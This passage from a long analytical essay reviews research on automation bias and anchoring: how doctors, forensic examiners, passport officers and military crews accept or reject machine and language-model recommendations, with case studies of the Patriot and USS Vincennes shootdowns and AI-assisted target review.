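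The 7 percent figure is a share of all the estimates, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so the rate among cases where the AI was wrong must be higher. But pathologists' estimates of tumour cells vary a good deal, and some experts would probably have crossed the threshold on a second attempt without any AI. No group repeated the task unaided, so there is no way to tell how many.

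Most of the influence was more gradual than these reversals. The experts tended to move part of the way towards the AI's estimate, as one would expect from anchoring, the pull of a first value on a later judgment. Rosbach and colleagues modelled this as a weighted average:

final estimate = (1 − *w*) × own estimate + *w* × AI estimate

If an expert estimates 20 percent without the AI, then sees its estimate of 40 percent and settles on 30, *w* is 0.5. If 20 percent was right, the expert has also crossed the threshold without fully accepting the AI's answer. When the researchers fitted separate weights to the two estimates, the weight was 0.55 for the experts' own and 0.44 for the AI's. The AI's weight was 0.48 with the ten-second limit and 0.41 without it.

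Giving a second opinion about half the weight is sensible if it is independent of one's own and about as accurate. The better evidence of bias is that the experts still moved towards the AI's estimates when those estimates were poor, although they moved less.

The experts abandoned the same number of correct judgments with and without time pressure, 19 out of 280. But their estimates in those cases were off by an average of 28 points under time pressure, compared with 19 points without it. With so few cases, that difference could be due to chance.

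More experienced pathologists relied on the AI somewhat less. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, found a larger effect of experience among 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated how suspicious mammograms looked after seeing a rating that supposedly came from an AI. In the main part of the experiment, 12 of the 40 suggested ratings were deliberately wrong. When the suggested rating was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20 percent of the time, the moderately experienced 25 percent and the very experienced 46 percent.

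Even the most experienced group, which had only five radiologists, did much worse when the suggestion was wrong. Some of the drop may have come from the mammograms themselves, because the study compared scans that had right suggestions with scans that had wrong ones, not aided and unaided readings of the same scan. Experience does not always help. In one of Mosier's later studies, experienced pilots were more likely to miss problems that the automation had not flagged.

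A language model can give a doctor a wrong diagnosis along with a written argument for it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT available. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. These physicians scored 73 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 percent for those who received correct advice throughout.

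The trial is good evidence that training does not make physicians immune to bad advice. It is weaker evidence of how much the bad advice lowered their scores, because the comparison group received correct advice rather than none. Physicians without any advice might also have scored below 85 percent.

### Experts doing their own work

Many of the people in these experiments were doing an unfamiliar task for course credit or a small fee. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) suggests that this explains much of the effect. Of the studies it compared, nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of those that found it used online workers, on tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two used people with relevant expertise but gave them tasks unlike their normal work. Three tested experts on realistic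 tasks and found much weaker evidence of bias. These groups add up to ten rather than nine, so at least one count is wrong. All four studies that found no bias had experts doing tasks from their own field.

Ziadeh and Knoche's explanation is that people with no stake in a task do the minimum. Online workers often earn more by finishing quickly, and a wrong answer has little consequence for them. This is a serious objection to applying the laboratory error rates directly to hospitals or armies.

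However, most of the studies that found bias also asked for predictions, which are harder to check than descriptions. Thirteen studies are too few to separate the effect of expertise from the effect of the task.

Expertise may also protect people better against commission errors than against omission errors. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), clinicians marked and labeled medical terms in patients' notes, sometimes with suggestions already filled in. They accepted more than 99 percent of the fully correct suggestions. When the software had marked the right words but mislabeled them, the median clinician accepted only 17 percent of the suggestions unchanged. Clinicians did less well when the software had marked the wrong words, keeping a third of those suggestions on average.

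But clinicians who were given suggestions also looked less carefully for terms the software had missed. The median clinician with suggestions found 58 percent of these terms, compared with 74 percent for clinicians without suggestions. A reviewer's detection rate would not reveal this problem because it leaves out omission errors.

### The Patriot shootdowns

On 23 March 2003, during the Iraq war, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both airmen. The Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars like the battery's own. The crew believed they were under attack and had about a minute to decide. Ten days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after the system misclassified the jet as a ballistic missile.

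The Tornado case is more complicated than a simple commission error because the one check that could have exposed the mistake seemed to confirm it. The battery had sent an electronic signal that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer automatically, and the Tornado did not answer, probably because its equipment had failed.

The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, which published its findings in 2004, identified several causes besides the crew's decision. The system's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles covered weapons from around the world and were much too broad for the threat from Iraq. The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so headquarters could not give the crew a wider picture of the airspace. The crew also lacked the codes for another method of identifying friendly aircraft. Their training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than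 spotting false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 on the Patriot's performance in the war. It criticised the equipment used to identify friendly aircraft and the poor exchange of information between air-defence systems. It also found that the Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software.

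That training made sense for the war the designers expected, in which large numbers of missiles would arrive too fast for people to assess each one. In Iraq there were few enemy missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in airspace covered by some 60 Patriot units. Almost everything in the sky was friendly, so a missile warning was much more likely to be false than it would have been under heavy attack. The panel also noted that with so many encounters, even a very rare failure was likely to kill someone eventually.

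*Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* argues that deciding how much to automate is a social and ethical choice as well as a technical one. The people who designed the Patriot's software and training made much of that choice years before the war. A more suspicious crew might have held fire long enough for the system to correct itself. But the actual crew had no reply from the aircraft and no proper link to headquarters, so they had little evidence for overruling the system.

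## Confirmation bias and anchoring after a recommendation is seen

The Patriot crew had almost no evidence to check the system's answer against. Most reviewers have more, but they usually see the machine's answer first, and this can change how they interpret the evidence. Someone who has read the label "tank" asks whether the vehicle is a tank rather than what it is, and people tend to answer that kind of question by looking for signs that the label is right.

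The signs reviewers find may be weak evidence. Tracks in the mud could come from a tank, but they could also come from a bulldozer. Reviewers can also start to see ambiguous evidence as support, for example by interpreting a canvas cover as camouflage when it should suggest a lorry.

Reviewers may also stop looking too early. Suppose a reviewer can check three features of the vehicle. Each looks right on 90 percent of real tanks and on 30 percent of lorries mislabelled as tanks, independently of the others. A reviewer who approves as soon as one feature fits will approve nearly every tank, but also 66 percent of the lorries. One who requires all three to fit will approve only 3 percent of the lorries, but reject 27 percent of the tanks.

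A reviewer can start out believing the software's label without being biased. If the software is right nine times in ten when it labels a vehicle a tank, the odds are 9 to 1 that the vehicle is a tank before the reviewer opens the picture. A blurred picture that fits a tank and a lorry equally well should not change those odds. A reviewer who sees the blur as tank-like because of the label, and treats the picture as three times as likely to come from a tank as from a lorry, mistakenly counts the label twice. The reviewer's odds rise to 27 to 1, and their confidence from 90 to 96 percent, although the picture added no evidence.

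### Three reasons for agreeing

A reviewer may approve a wrong label because it came from a machine, when they might have doubted the same label from a colleague. They may be holding on to whatever they heard first, regardless of who said it. Or they may accept the label because it fits something they already believed, for example that enemy tanks are using this road.

To tell these apart, an experimenter could show participants the same pictures with the same labels, some of them wrong, and randomly vary the conditions. Some participants would hear that software had produced the labels, and others that an analyst had. Some would see the label before the picture, and others after it. A briefing would lead some to expect tanks and others lorries. A control group would judge the pictures without labels, to show how many mistakes people make anyway.

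| Reason for agreeing | Label from software or an analyst | Label before or after the picture | Label fits or contradicts the briefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference to machines | Follows software more | No difference | No difference |
| Holding on to the first suggestion | No difference | Follows it more when it comes first | No difference |
| Fit with prior belief | No difference | No difference | Follows it more when it fits |

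The briefing would have to contain no real information, since otherwise following it would be sensible. Participants who saw the label second should not have to give an answer before seeing it, because people also defend answers they have already given.

Two experiments on judging teachers used a similar design but did not vary the order. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. They were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert. The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, a pattern called selective adherence. Again, it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person.

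Selective adherence weakens the common argument that governments should use algorithms because a neutral calculation will correct officials' prejudices. Suppose software wrongly flags 100 honest claimants in each of two groups, and officials accept 80 percent of the flags in one group and 60 percent in the other. The software has treated the groups equally, but 80 honest people in the first group face an investigation, compared with 60 in the second. Whether officials behave this way is less clear. A later experiment with Dutch civil servants did not find the pattern, although it took place soon after a scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits, which may have made them more careful.

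### A model of anchoring

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, describe the pull of advice and the pull of prior belief in a single equation. For a vehicle that is either a tank or a lorry, it becomes

final odds of a tank = *E*ᵃ × *M*ᵇ × *P*ᶜ

*P* is the odds that the vehicle is a tank before the reviewer sees anything. *M* is the probability of the machine's label if the vehicle is a tank, divided by its probability if the vehicle is a lorry, and *E* is the same ratio for the picture. If the exponents *a*, *b* and *c* all equal 1, the equation is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising beliefs from evidence. In anchoring, the reviewer gives too much weight to the machine's label, so *b* is greater than 1. In confirmation bias, the reviewer gives too much weight to the prior belief, so *c* is greater than 1.

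Suppose the label is nine times as likely for a tank as for a lorry, and the picture shows a canvas cover that is four times as likely on a lorry as on a tank. A reviewer with no prior expectation should arrive at odds of 9/4 for a tank, or a 69 percent chance. If that reviewer is anchored, with *b* = 2, the odds rise to 9²/4 = 81/4, or about 20 to 1. A second reviewer might weight the label correctly but expect tanks at 3 to 1 and overweight that expectation, with *c* = 2. The odds are again 3² × 9/4 = 81/4. Both reviewers approve the label with the same confidence, so nobody could tell from their approvals which bias affected each of them.

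Overweighting a prior belief can also lead a reviewer to reject a recommendation. A reviewer who initially thought a lorry three times as likely as a tank should put the chance of a tank at 43 percent after seeing the label and the picture. With *c* equal to 2, the reviewer puts it at only 20 percent.

The model treats the label and the picture as separate pieces of evidence, so it does not easily describe a label that changes how the picture looks to the reviewer. Multiplication also gives the same result in any order, so the equation alone cannot explain why it would matter which one the reviewer saw first.

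A common psychological explanation of anchoring is that people start from the answer they were given, adjust away from it, and stop once they reach something plausible, because adjusting further takes effort. Rastogi and colleagues tested this with 47 online workers who predicted whether students would pass a class. The workers rejected deliberately wrong AI predictions 48 percent of the time when they had 10 seconds, and 67 percent when they had 25.

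In a second experiment, with 479 workers, people were right 61.9 percent of the time without the AI's prediction and between 61 and 61.9 percent with it. The AI itself was right 60 percent of the time. But on questions that the AI got wrong with low confidence, unaided people were right 61.8 percent of the time, while the groups that saw its prediction were right only 36 to 44 percent of the time. They made up for this by doing better on the questions the AI got right. Lack of time does not explain the gap, because one group that saw the prediction had the same 25 seconds for these questions as the unaided group and was right only 37.5 percent of the time. This pattern would do more harm than good on a target list, where missing an AI error is worse than rejecting a correct recommendation.

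Some of this effect may not be anchoring, however. The researchers had told participants that the AI was right 85 percent of the time, and people who believed that had good reason to follow it.

### Questioning a model that is usually right

A reviewer who can question an AI system about its answer should have a better chance of finding its mistakes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Confirmation bias* with 192 people recruited online. Each person answered four hard two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave a probability for each answer, talked to an OpenAI model from 2023, and then gave a final probability. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Its own answers, which the researchers had collected beforehand, were right on exactly three of each person's four questions.

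Participants were right 55 percent of the time before the conversation and 71 percent afterwards. The model alone was right 75 percent of the time, so participants would have done better to accept all its answers.

Each of the 192 participants faced one wrong answer from the model, and 72 of them ended up right, a detection rate of 37.5 percent. Their overall accuracy implies that they also rejected about 18 percent of the model's right answers. On these figures, their review did more harm than good unless a missed error was at least 1.4 times as bad as a false rejection.

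Even the 72 successes overstate how well people spotted errors. In 20 of them, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. Another 12 had other explanations, such as a participant already knowing the answer or entering the opposite of what they meant. In the remaining 40, participants noticed a contradiction in the model's responses or worked out the answer from information in them.

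The conversations made people more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. The odds they gave to its answer typically rose 4.5-fold when it was right and 2.2-fold when it was wrong.

Before the conversation, half of the participants read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer. This made them more cautious. Their odds on the model's answer rose about 2.9-fold, compared with 5-fold for the others, and they were right more often when the model was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73 percent, against 69 percent for the others, but this difference could be due to chance. The probabilities they gave were further from the truth on average, because they put less trust in a model that was usually right.

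### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

For their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers and let them check the model's claims online. Each worked through 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks and was paid $17.50 per question. For each question, they gave a first probability, read an answer and an argument from a 2023 version of GPT-4, gave a second probability, researched for about 20 minutes, and gave a final probability. GPT-4's answers were again right 75 percent of the time. Half of the participants also received a list of questions to look into, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

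People with the list were right 73 percent of the time and people without it 74 percent. A separate group of ten, who searched the web without any AI, were also right 73 percent of the time, and the best two beat all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Ten people are too few for a reliable comparison, but their scores varied much more than the others', as one would expect if seeing the answers moved everyone's accuracy closer to GPT-4's.

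On average, participants first gave the right answer a probability of about 54 percent. By the end, this had risen to 79 percent for those without the list and 76 percent for those with it. But online research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers, even among those who received an extra $15 for nearly every question they got right. The total rise in confidence was smaller for wrong answers than for right ones, so people had some ability to tell them apart.

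Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of GPT-4's claims, including claims that had no bearing on the answer. One question asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." Both options began with the same words, and one of GPT-4's suggestions was to check that those words meant "At the funeral, I". Someone who confirmed this might trust GPT-4 more without learning anything about which option was better.

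The instructions may have encouraged this kind of checking. In the first wave of the experiment, people who finished early had to spend the remaining time verifying claims in GPT-4's answer. In that wave, people with the list did slightly worse than people without it (72 versus 74 percent). In the second wave, the researchers dropped this instruction and added the bonus, and the difference disappeared.

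The rise in confidence is weaker evidence of bias than it appears. Questions that misled GPT-4 may also have misleading material online, so people who had never seen its answer might have moved in the same direction. The answers also always came from a machine, so the experiment cannot show whether people held on to them because a machine gave them or because they had seen them first.

Earlier results were more encouraging. In 2022, Bowman and others found that people who talked to a language model did better on two tests than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that, on the test of factual knowledge, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. One possible explanation is that people answered the questions they knew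 and otherwise accepted the model's answer. That strategy works as long as people know things the model doesn't, but it doesn't require them to recognise a bad answer, and it will help less as models learn more.

However, long conversations may be a sign of hard questions. The other test, on reading comprehension, showed no link between conversation length and accuracy, so this explanation accounts for at most half of the earlier result.

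Today's models are far more capable than the 2023 models in both of Recchia and colleagues' experiments. Many successful participants in the first experiment caught the model contradicting itself, and this method will work less often with a model that gives consistent answers even when it is wrong.

### Judging before or after the advice

People clearly change their judgments after seeing advice, as the pathologists did when they moved part of the way towards the AI's estimates. It is harder to say how much forming a judgment before seeing the advice alters this effect.

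The adjustment explanation predicts that a recommendation will influence reviewers less if they make their own judgment first. If a reviewer's unaided estimate is 20 percent, the machine's estimate is 40 percent, and people move only a quarter of the way from their starting point towards the other figure, a reviewer who judges first ends at 25 percent and one who starts from the machine's figure ends at 35. But all of Recchia and colleagues' participants gave their own probability first, and they still moved towards wrong answers. Most began close to 50 percent, so they had little opinion of their own to defend. People with firmer opinions may behave more like those in Berger's data, who mostly kept their first answer even when the AI was right.

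Neither Recchia's experiments nor Rastogi's directly compared deciding before seeing the recommendation with deciding after, so the case for deciding first as a remedy has to rest on other evidence.

### The USS Vincennes

A reviewer's prior belief can also come from a source other than the machine and lead them to disregard correct information the machine provides. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had tracked the airliner accurately. According to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the recorded data showed the aircraft climbing steadily to 13,500 feet. But the crew identified it as an F-14 fighter, and in the last half-minute before the captain decided to fire, one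 of them reported that it was descending. *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that they also thought it was flying at a fighter's speed.

The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence reports had warned of one around the Fourth of July weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, the joint military and civilian airport from which the airliner took off. The Vincennes was already fighting Iranian gunboats. An operator then picked up an identification signal that Iranian F-14s were known to use. *The Fog of War*, by the Naval History and Heritage Command, explains that the signal came from a plane on the ground and that the operator mistakenly matched it to the airliner. A sailor checked the flight schedule but overlooked the airliner's listing, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late and the schedule involved two time zones.

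After that, the crew was testing the hypothesis that the aircraft was an F-14, and much of the later evidence fitted it. The aircraft was heading towards the ship and did not answer radio warnings. The captain thought it unusual that the aircraft was three or four miles from the centre of a civilian air corridor, although the corridor was 20 miles wide. All of this was also consistent with an airliner on its normal route whose pilots were not listening to the warning frequencies. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight, but nobody else questioned the F-14 label.

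The altitude reports are harder to explain because a steady climb is not ambiguous. The Los Angeles Times noted in *Tragedy Without Blame* that another American ship nearby read the same information correctly. Three other members of the Vincennes crew supported the report of a descent, but the investigation could not establish whether they concluded this independently. The crew may have misread the numbers because they expected an attack. *The Vicennes incident* explores another possibility, that the crew confused the computer-assigned track numbers of the airliner and another aircraft. In that case they may have correctly read the other aircraft's altitude, and their expectations would help explain only why nobody noticed the mix-up.

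William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued in his endorsement of the investigation that a correct altitude report would probably not have changed the captain's decision. The captain had less than five minutes to deal with an unidentified aircraft that was approaching from a military airfield and not answering, and Crowe thought he had acted reasonably.

Aegis did not recommend firing and could not identify aircraft types, so strictly speaking the crew did not reject a recommendation. But if their expectations led them to misread the altitude, they made the same kind of mistake as a reviewer who rejects a correct recommendation because it does not fit what they expect. If the software had labelled the plane an airliner, the crew might have rejected that label too. More suspicion of the machine might have helped the Patriot crew, but it would have made it even easier for the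 Vincennes crew to dismiss a correct reading.

Crowe recommended looking into a way for the ship's large screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The crew's individual consoles gave the altitude as a number, so a crew member could look at a correct reading without noticing that the aircraft was climbing.

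## Choosing from a ranked list

A reviewer who checks one vehicle against one label only has to decide whether the label is right. Fingerprint examiners, passport officers and targeting staff often get a list instead, with the software's best candidate at the top. They have to decide whether any entry is right and, if so, which one.

A list gives the reviewer more chances to go wrong. Someone who wrongly accepts 1 percent of non-matching faces will make at least one false match in about 40 percent of 50-face lists, if the errors are independent. Non-matching entries are also hard to dismiss because the software selected them for their resemblance to the target, and a bigger database contains closer lookalikes. Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, point to this problem in the case of Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer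 whom the FBI wrongly linked to the 2004 Madrid train bombings. The software had searched tens of millions of prints and found his, which was remarkably similar to the print from Madrid.

### Attention at the top of the list

People tend to favour the first option they see, even when the order is random. Dror and Wertheim tested whether this affects experts by slipping test cases into the normal work of 23 fingerprint examiners, who did not know they were in a study. Each examiner received 160 fingermarks of low or medium quality, each with a list of 10 or 20 candidate prints. About half of the lists contained the true match, which the researchers placed first, near the top, near the bottom or last. The examiners had to judge every candidate a match, a non-match or inconclusive, making 55,200 comparisons in all. Dror and colleagues published a journal version of the study in 2012.

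Examiners spent longer on the true match when it was first on the list. They missed more matches when they compared quickly, and in quick comparisons they were more likely to miss a match that was lower on the list. But position alone had no significant effect on how many matches they missed.

The table applies the results to 1,000 ten-candidate lists, each containing one true match. The misses come from the rates Dror and Wertheim measured, and the false matches come from the statistical models they fitted to lists containing the true match.

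| Per 1,000 lists | True match first | True match eighth |
|---|---|---|
| True matches missed | 258 | 303 |
| False matches | 12 | 13 |
| False matches, leaving out likely misclicks | 1 | 3 |

Examiners missed the match 45 more times when it came eighth than when it came first, but that difference could be due to chance. When the match came tenth, they missed it only 24 percent of the time, slightly less often than when it came first. The bottom row is based on only a few errors.

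Most of the experiment's 49 false matches were in the first two positions, possibly because the software had ranked the prints that looked most like the mark highest. Dror and Wertheim reply that some examiners chose a print near the top even though the true match was further down the same list, but this doesn't rule out that explanation, since a close lookalike can fool someone wherever the true match is. Their second experiment is more helpful because they shuffled some of the lists, and the 31 false matches again tended to be near the top. In a third experiment, position had no significant effect on either misses or the time examiners spent on the true match.

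*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) summarises this work as showing that examiners more often identified the print at the top of the list, whether or not it matched. The results fit that summary for false matches but are much less clear for true matches.

Paying more attention to the top of the list can also be sensible, because most true matches appear there. In the second experiment, the odds of missing the match were nearly 50 percent higher in shuffled lists, though this may be partly because shuffling also gave the true matches lower scores. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* (Gibb and Riemen, 2023) describes a proposal for police to hide the scores and shuffle the candidates, and the experiment's result is a reason for caution about it.

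The order of candidates probably matters more in laboratories that let examiners stop once they find a match. If an examiner there wrongly accepts the second candidate, nobody looks at a true match in eighth place.

### Trained staff and long lists

Reviewers can choose badly from a list even when its order carries no information. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested staff at the Australian Passport Office, who use face recognition to catch people applying under a second name. Each test showed an applicant's photograph and eight similar faces that software had picked from more than a million passport photographs. Half of the lists included an older picture of the applicant, in a random position. Participants had 18 seconds to pick out the older picture or say that it was not there.

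The 24 officers who routinely checked such lists were right 48.1 percent of the time, and 48 untrained people were right 47.6 percent of the time. Officers with longer service did no better. Seven specialist examiners, who compare faces in suspected fraud cases, scored 69.1 percent. They missed the applicant about as often as the others but chose the wrong face less often. White and colleagues could not say whether the specialists' advantage came from training, feedback or the kind of person who takes the job.

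The routine officers made an average of 60 such checks a day, so lack of practice does not explain their scores. People may learn little from practice when they seldom find out whether they were right.

Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018), in *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*, found that both experienced reviewers and beginners made more false matches and fewer correct ones with lists of 100 faces than with shorter lists. Correct answers tended to come quickly. When people searched and found no match, they often went on to guess.

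The layout of a list also affects how often people choose wrongly. In *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026) asked 180 untrained people to study a face for five seconds and then look for it in a list of 50, based on the system Italian police use. When the face was absent, people wrongly chose someone in 28 percent of lists laid out as a grid, compared with 41 percent when they saw four faces at a time and 40 percent when they saw one. Eyewitness research, by contrast, has often found fewer false choices when witnesses see faces one at a time. But witnesses work from memory, while these participants could call up the original face for comparison.

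### Scores and verdicts

Software can influence a reviewer by stating a verdict, such as "same person", or by giving a score. Verdicts have the clearer effect. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, showed volunteers 12 pairs of faces and asked how certain they were that each pair showed the same person. Some saw no verdict. Others saw "same person" or "different people" beside each pair and were told it came from a computer or a human. The researchers varied the verdicts so that each pair appeared with both. After exclusions, they analysed the answers of 343 people.

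| Verdict shown | Different people wrongly judged the same | Same person correctly judged the same |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

A reviewer checking a wrong "same person" verdict would catch the error 75 percent of the time, but would reject 81 percent of the same pairs if shown no verdict. It made no difference whether the verdict came from a computer or a human, which is evidence against the explanation that reviewers are especially deferential to machines.

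Howard and colleagues conclude that the verdicts changed how much resemblance people required before calling two faces the same, while their ability to tell faces apart changed little. The volunteers may still have paid slightly less attention when shown "same person" verdicts, because that ability was slightly lower, though not significantly. They also had unlimited time and nothing else to do. Following the verdicts was not irrational, since the volunteers did not know that the verdicts were right only half the time.

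Other experiments have found a similar influence. In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, by Fysh and Bindemann (2018), people were generally less accurate when the system gave a wrong verdict than when it reported no result. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, by Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), found that the system swayed people more when masks made the faces harder to compare. Difficulty doesn't fully explain this influence, however. In *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, Carragher and Hancock (2022) had a system make mistakes only on pairs that more than 89 percent of people judge correctly. Participants still failed to correct many of the mistakes, and they overruled many of the system's correct answers.

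The stated accuracy of a system affects how often people accept its wrong answers and reject its right ones. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), 94 people used a face-matching system that was right about 93 percent of the time. When the screen listed the system's accuracy as 70 percent instead of 95, their odds of answering correctly rose by about 44 percent where the system was wrong and fell by 17 percent where it was right.

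The evidence on confidence scores is weaker. Stewart and Kukucka showed 149 online participants a picture of a robber and three candidates, all presumably innocent, with randomly assigned confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated the candidate with the highest score as most similar to the robber, at an average of 4.2 out of 7, compared with 3.2 for the candidate with the lowest score. But they were about equally likely to name any of the three as the culprit.

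In a second task, invented biographies did affect the choice. Of those who named someone, 51 percent chose the man with a record of similar crimes, and only 23 percent chose the man who had served in the Coast Guard. The two tasks used men of different races, so comparing their results doesn't isolate the difference between scores and biographies. Most participants also failed an attention check, which may have hidden an effect of the scores.

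Among the Italian participants, similarity percentages had no significant effect on accuracy. The percentages may have done harm when people saw one face at a time and the right face was absent. In that case, the rate of false choices was 24 percent without percentages, 44 percent with them, and 52 percent when people were also told to ignore them. Each group had only 20 people, so these differences could be due to chance.

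If the results for faces carry over, reviewers of targets may be swayed more by a verdict, such as a box marked "tank", than by a score, such as "85 percent".

### Options missing from the list

A reviewer cannot choose a candidate that the software left out. In an earlier test on police mugshots, the software used in White's experiments put a matching picture among its top eight candidates in about 90 percent of searches. A reviewer who recognised every match on those lists would still have missed the match in about one in ten searches.

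In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) argues that this problem differs from automation bias, in which the commander can still see the alternatives. In the triage trap, the software has already removed them, so telling the commander to be more sceptical does not bring them back.

Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, describes a training exercise in which software monitored a hotel's cameras. A man in a simple disguise left by a side exit with his head lowered, and the software gave that camera's footage a low priority. An analyst found him only because another sensor suggested he had left, which prompted a search of the recording, where the analyst recognised his walk. This is one anecdote, but it illustrates that reviewers need a source outside the list to discover what is missing from it.

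Reviewers can also fail to choose "none of these" even when it is on the screen. In Stewart and Kukucka's task with scores, 74 percent of participants named one of the three innocent men. Police line-ups offer some protection against this error because they mix the suspect with people known to be innocent, so police can recognize some wrong choices. A software list lacks this check because every face on it is a potential suspect.

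### Approving in batches

None of these experiments tested batch approval, in which one decision covers many recommendations. In a batch of 20 targets with a 10 percent base rate of error, about two are wrong. Reviewer A from the earlier example, judging each target separately, would reject on average 1.2 of the wrong ones and 1.8 of the right ones. A reviewer who must approve or refuse the whole batch can either let both wrong targets through or lose 18 right ones. A canvas cover on one vehicle will rarely be enough to make that reviewer refuse the other 19 targets.

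Reviewers who have to click a response for every item may still not judge each item separately. In the main fingerprint experiment, 37 of the 49 false matches were on lists where the examiner had reported more than one match, although at most one could be right. Examiners suggested that they had clicked twice by accident or had got into the habit of pressing the wrong button.

Approving a batch is less worrying if someone has already examined each entry, as lawyers and other staff do before an American commander approves a target list. But the commander may be relying on a hurried check.

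### From whether to strike to which target first

The experiments on position, list length and layout described here all concern fingerprints or faces, and their results may not carry over to targets. A fingerprint list contains at most one true match, so accepting one candidate means rejecting the rest, whereas a target list can contain fifty valid targets or none. A target list may also be ordered by military value rather than by how likely each entry is to be correct. If reviewers look hardest at the top of such a list, the less valuable targets get the least scrutiny. The law permits the least civilian harm in attacks on those targets, because that harm is weighed against the expected military advantage.

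A long list may also change the question a commander asks, from whether to strike a target to which target to strike first. Suppose a commander has 100 lawful targets and enough missiles for 30. The staff spend the meeting on whether number 28 should change places with number 34. Moving a target down needs little justification, while removing it means arguing that work already done was mistaken. When more missiles arrive, the next 30 targets move up. Each has passed a legal review, but perhaps nobody has asked whether striking it is still worthwhile. The supply of missiles, rather than the commander's judgment, then limits the strikes. Talbert makes the related point that recommendations can lead to strikes a commander would otherwise have skipped.

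Defenders of the process can answer that commanders decide whether to fight before they discuss individual targets, and that validation already includes checking whether each strike serves their objectives. Ranking also forces staff to compare targets, which can expose weak ones. These are good answers when validation is recent and the commander can easily stop partway down the list, but weaker when the list is months old or superiors measure success by the number of targets struck.

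Talbert argues from reasoning and examples, without data. Researchers could test the argument directly by giving officers the same lawful targets either one at a time or as a ranked list, with "strike none" as an explicit choice, and comparing how many they approved.

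## Time pressure, workload and rare errors

Checking a recommendation takes time, whether the reviewer is opening the drone picture, reading past the top of a list or phoning someone near the building. The time available for each item depends on how many items arrive and how many reviewers share them. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each target, a figure reported from Gaza, gets through 180 an hour.

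If, for example, software produced 1,000 targets in 24 hours, one reviewer working the whole time would have 86 seconds for each. Twenty reviewers would have about 29 minutes per target if they all worked the full 24 hours, or just under ten minutes if they each worked an eight-hour shift. A large daily total therefore does not prove that review was hasty, because the time available also depends on how many people did the reviewing and how many of them had to look at each target.

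Reviewers can be under pressure even when they have enough time on average. Suppose the lone reviewer needs an average of 80 seconds per target, slightly less than the 86 available. If targets arrive at random and some take longer to review than others, the simplest queueing model predicts an average wait of nearly 17 minutes before the reviewer opens a target. Cutting the average review to 60 seconds reduces the wait to just over two minutes. The reviewer therefore has a strong reason to hurry when the target is a vehicle that may drive away.

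### How haste leads to errors

Psychologists often explain the trade-off between speed and accuracy with the drift-diffusion model. In this model, a person takes in noisy evidence bit by bit and keeps a running total. Some of the evidence favours "approve" and some favours "reject", and the person decides when the total reaches a limit on either side. If the total starts midway between the limits, the probability of a correct decision is

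P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2*va*/*s*²))

Here *v* is the strength of the evidence, *a* is how much evidence the reviewer needs before deciding, and *s* is the noise level. Time pressure lowers *a*. If *v* and *s* are both 1, halving *a* from 1 to 0.5 raises the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer approves from 12 to 27 percent. It also cuts the average time the reviewer spends weighing the evidence by about 70 percent.

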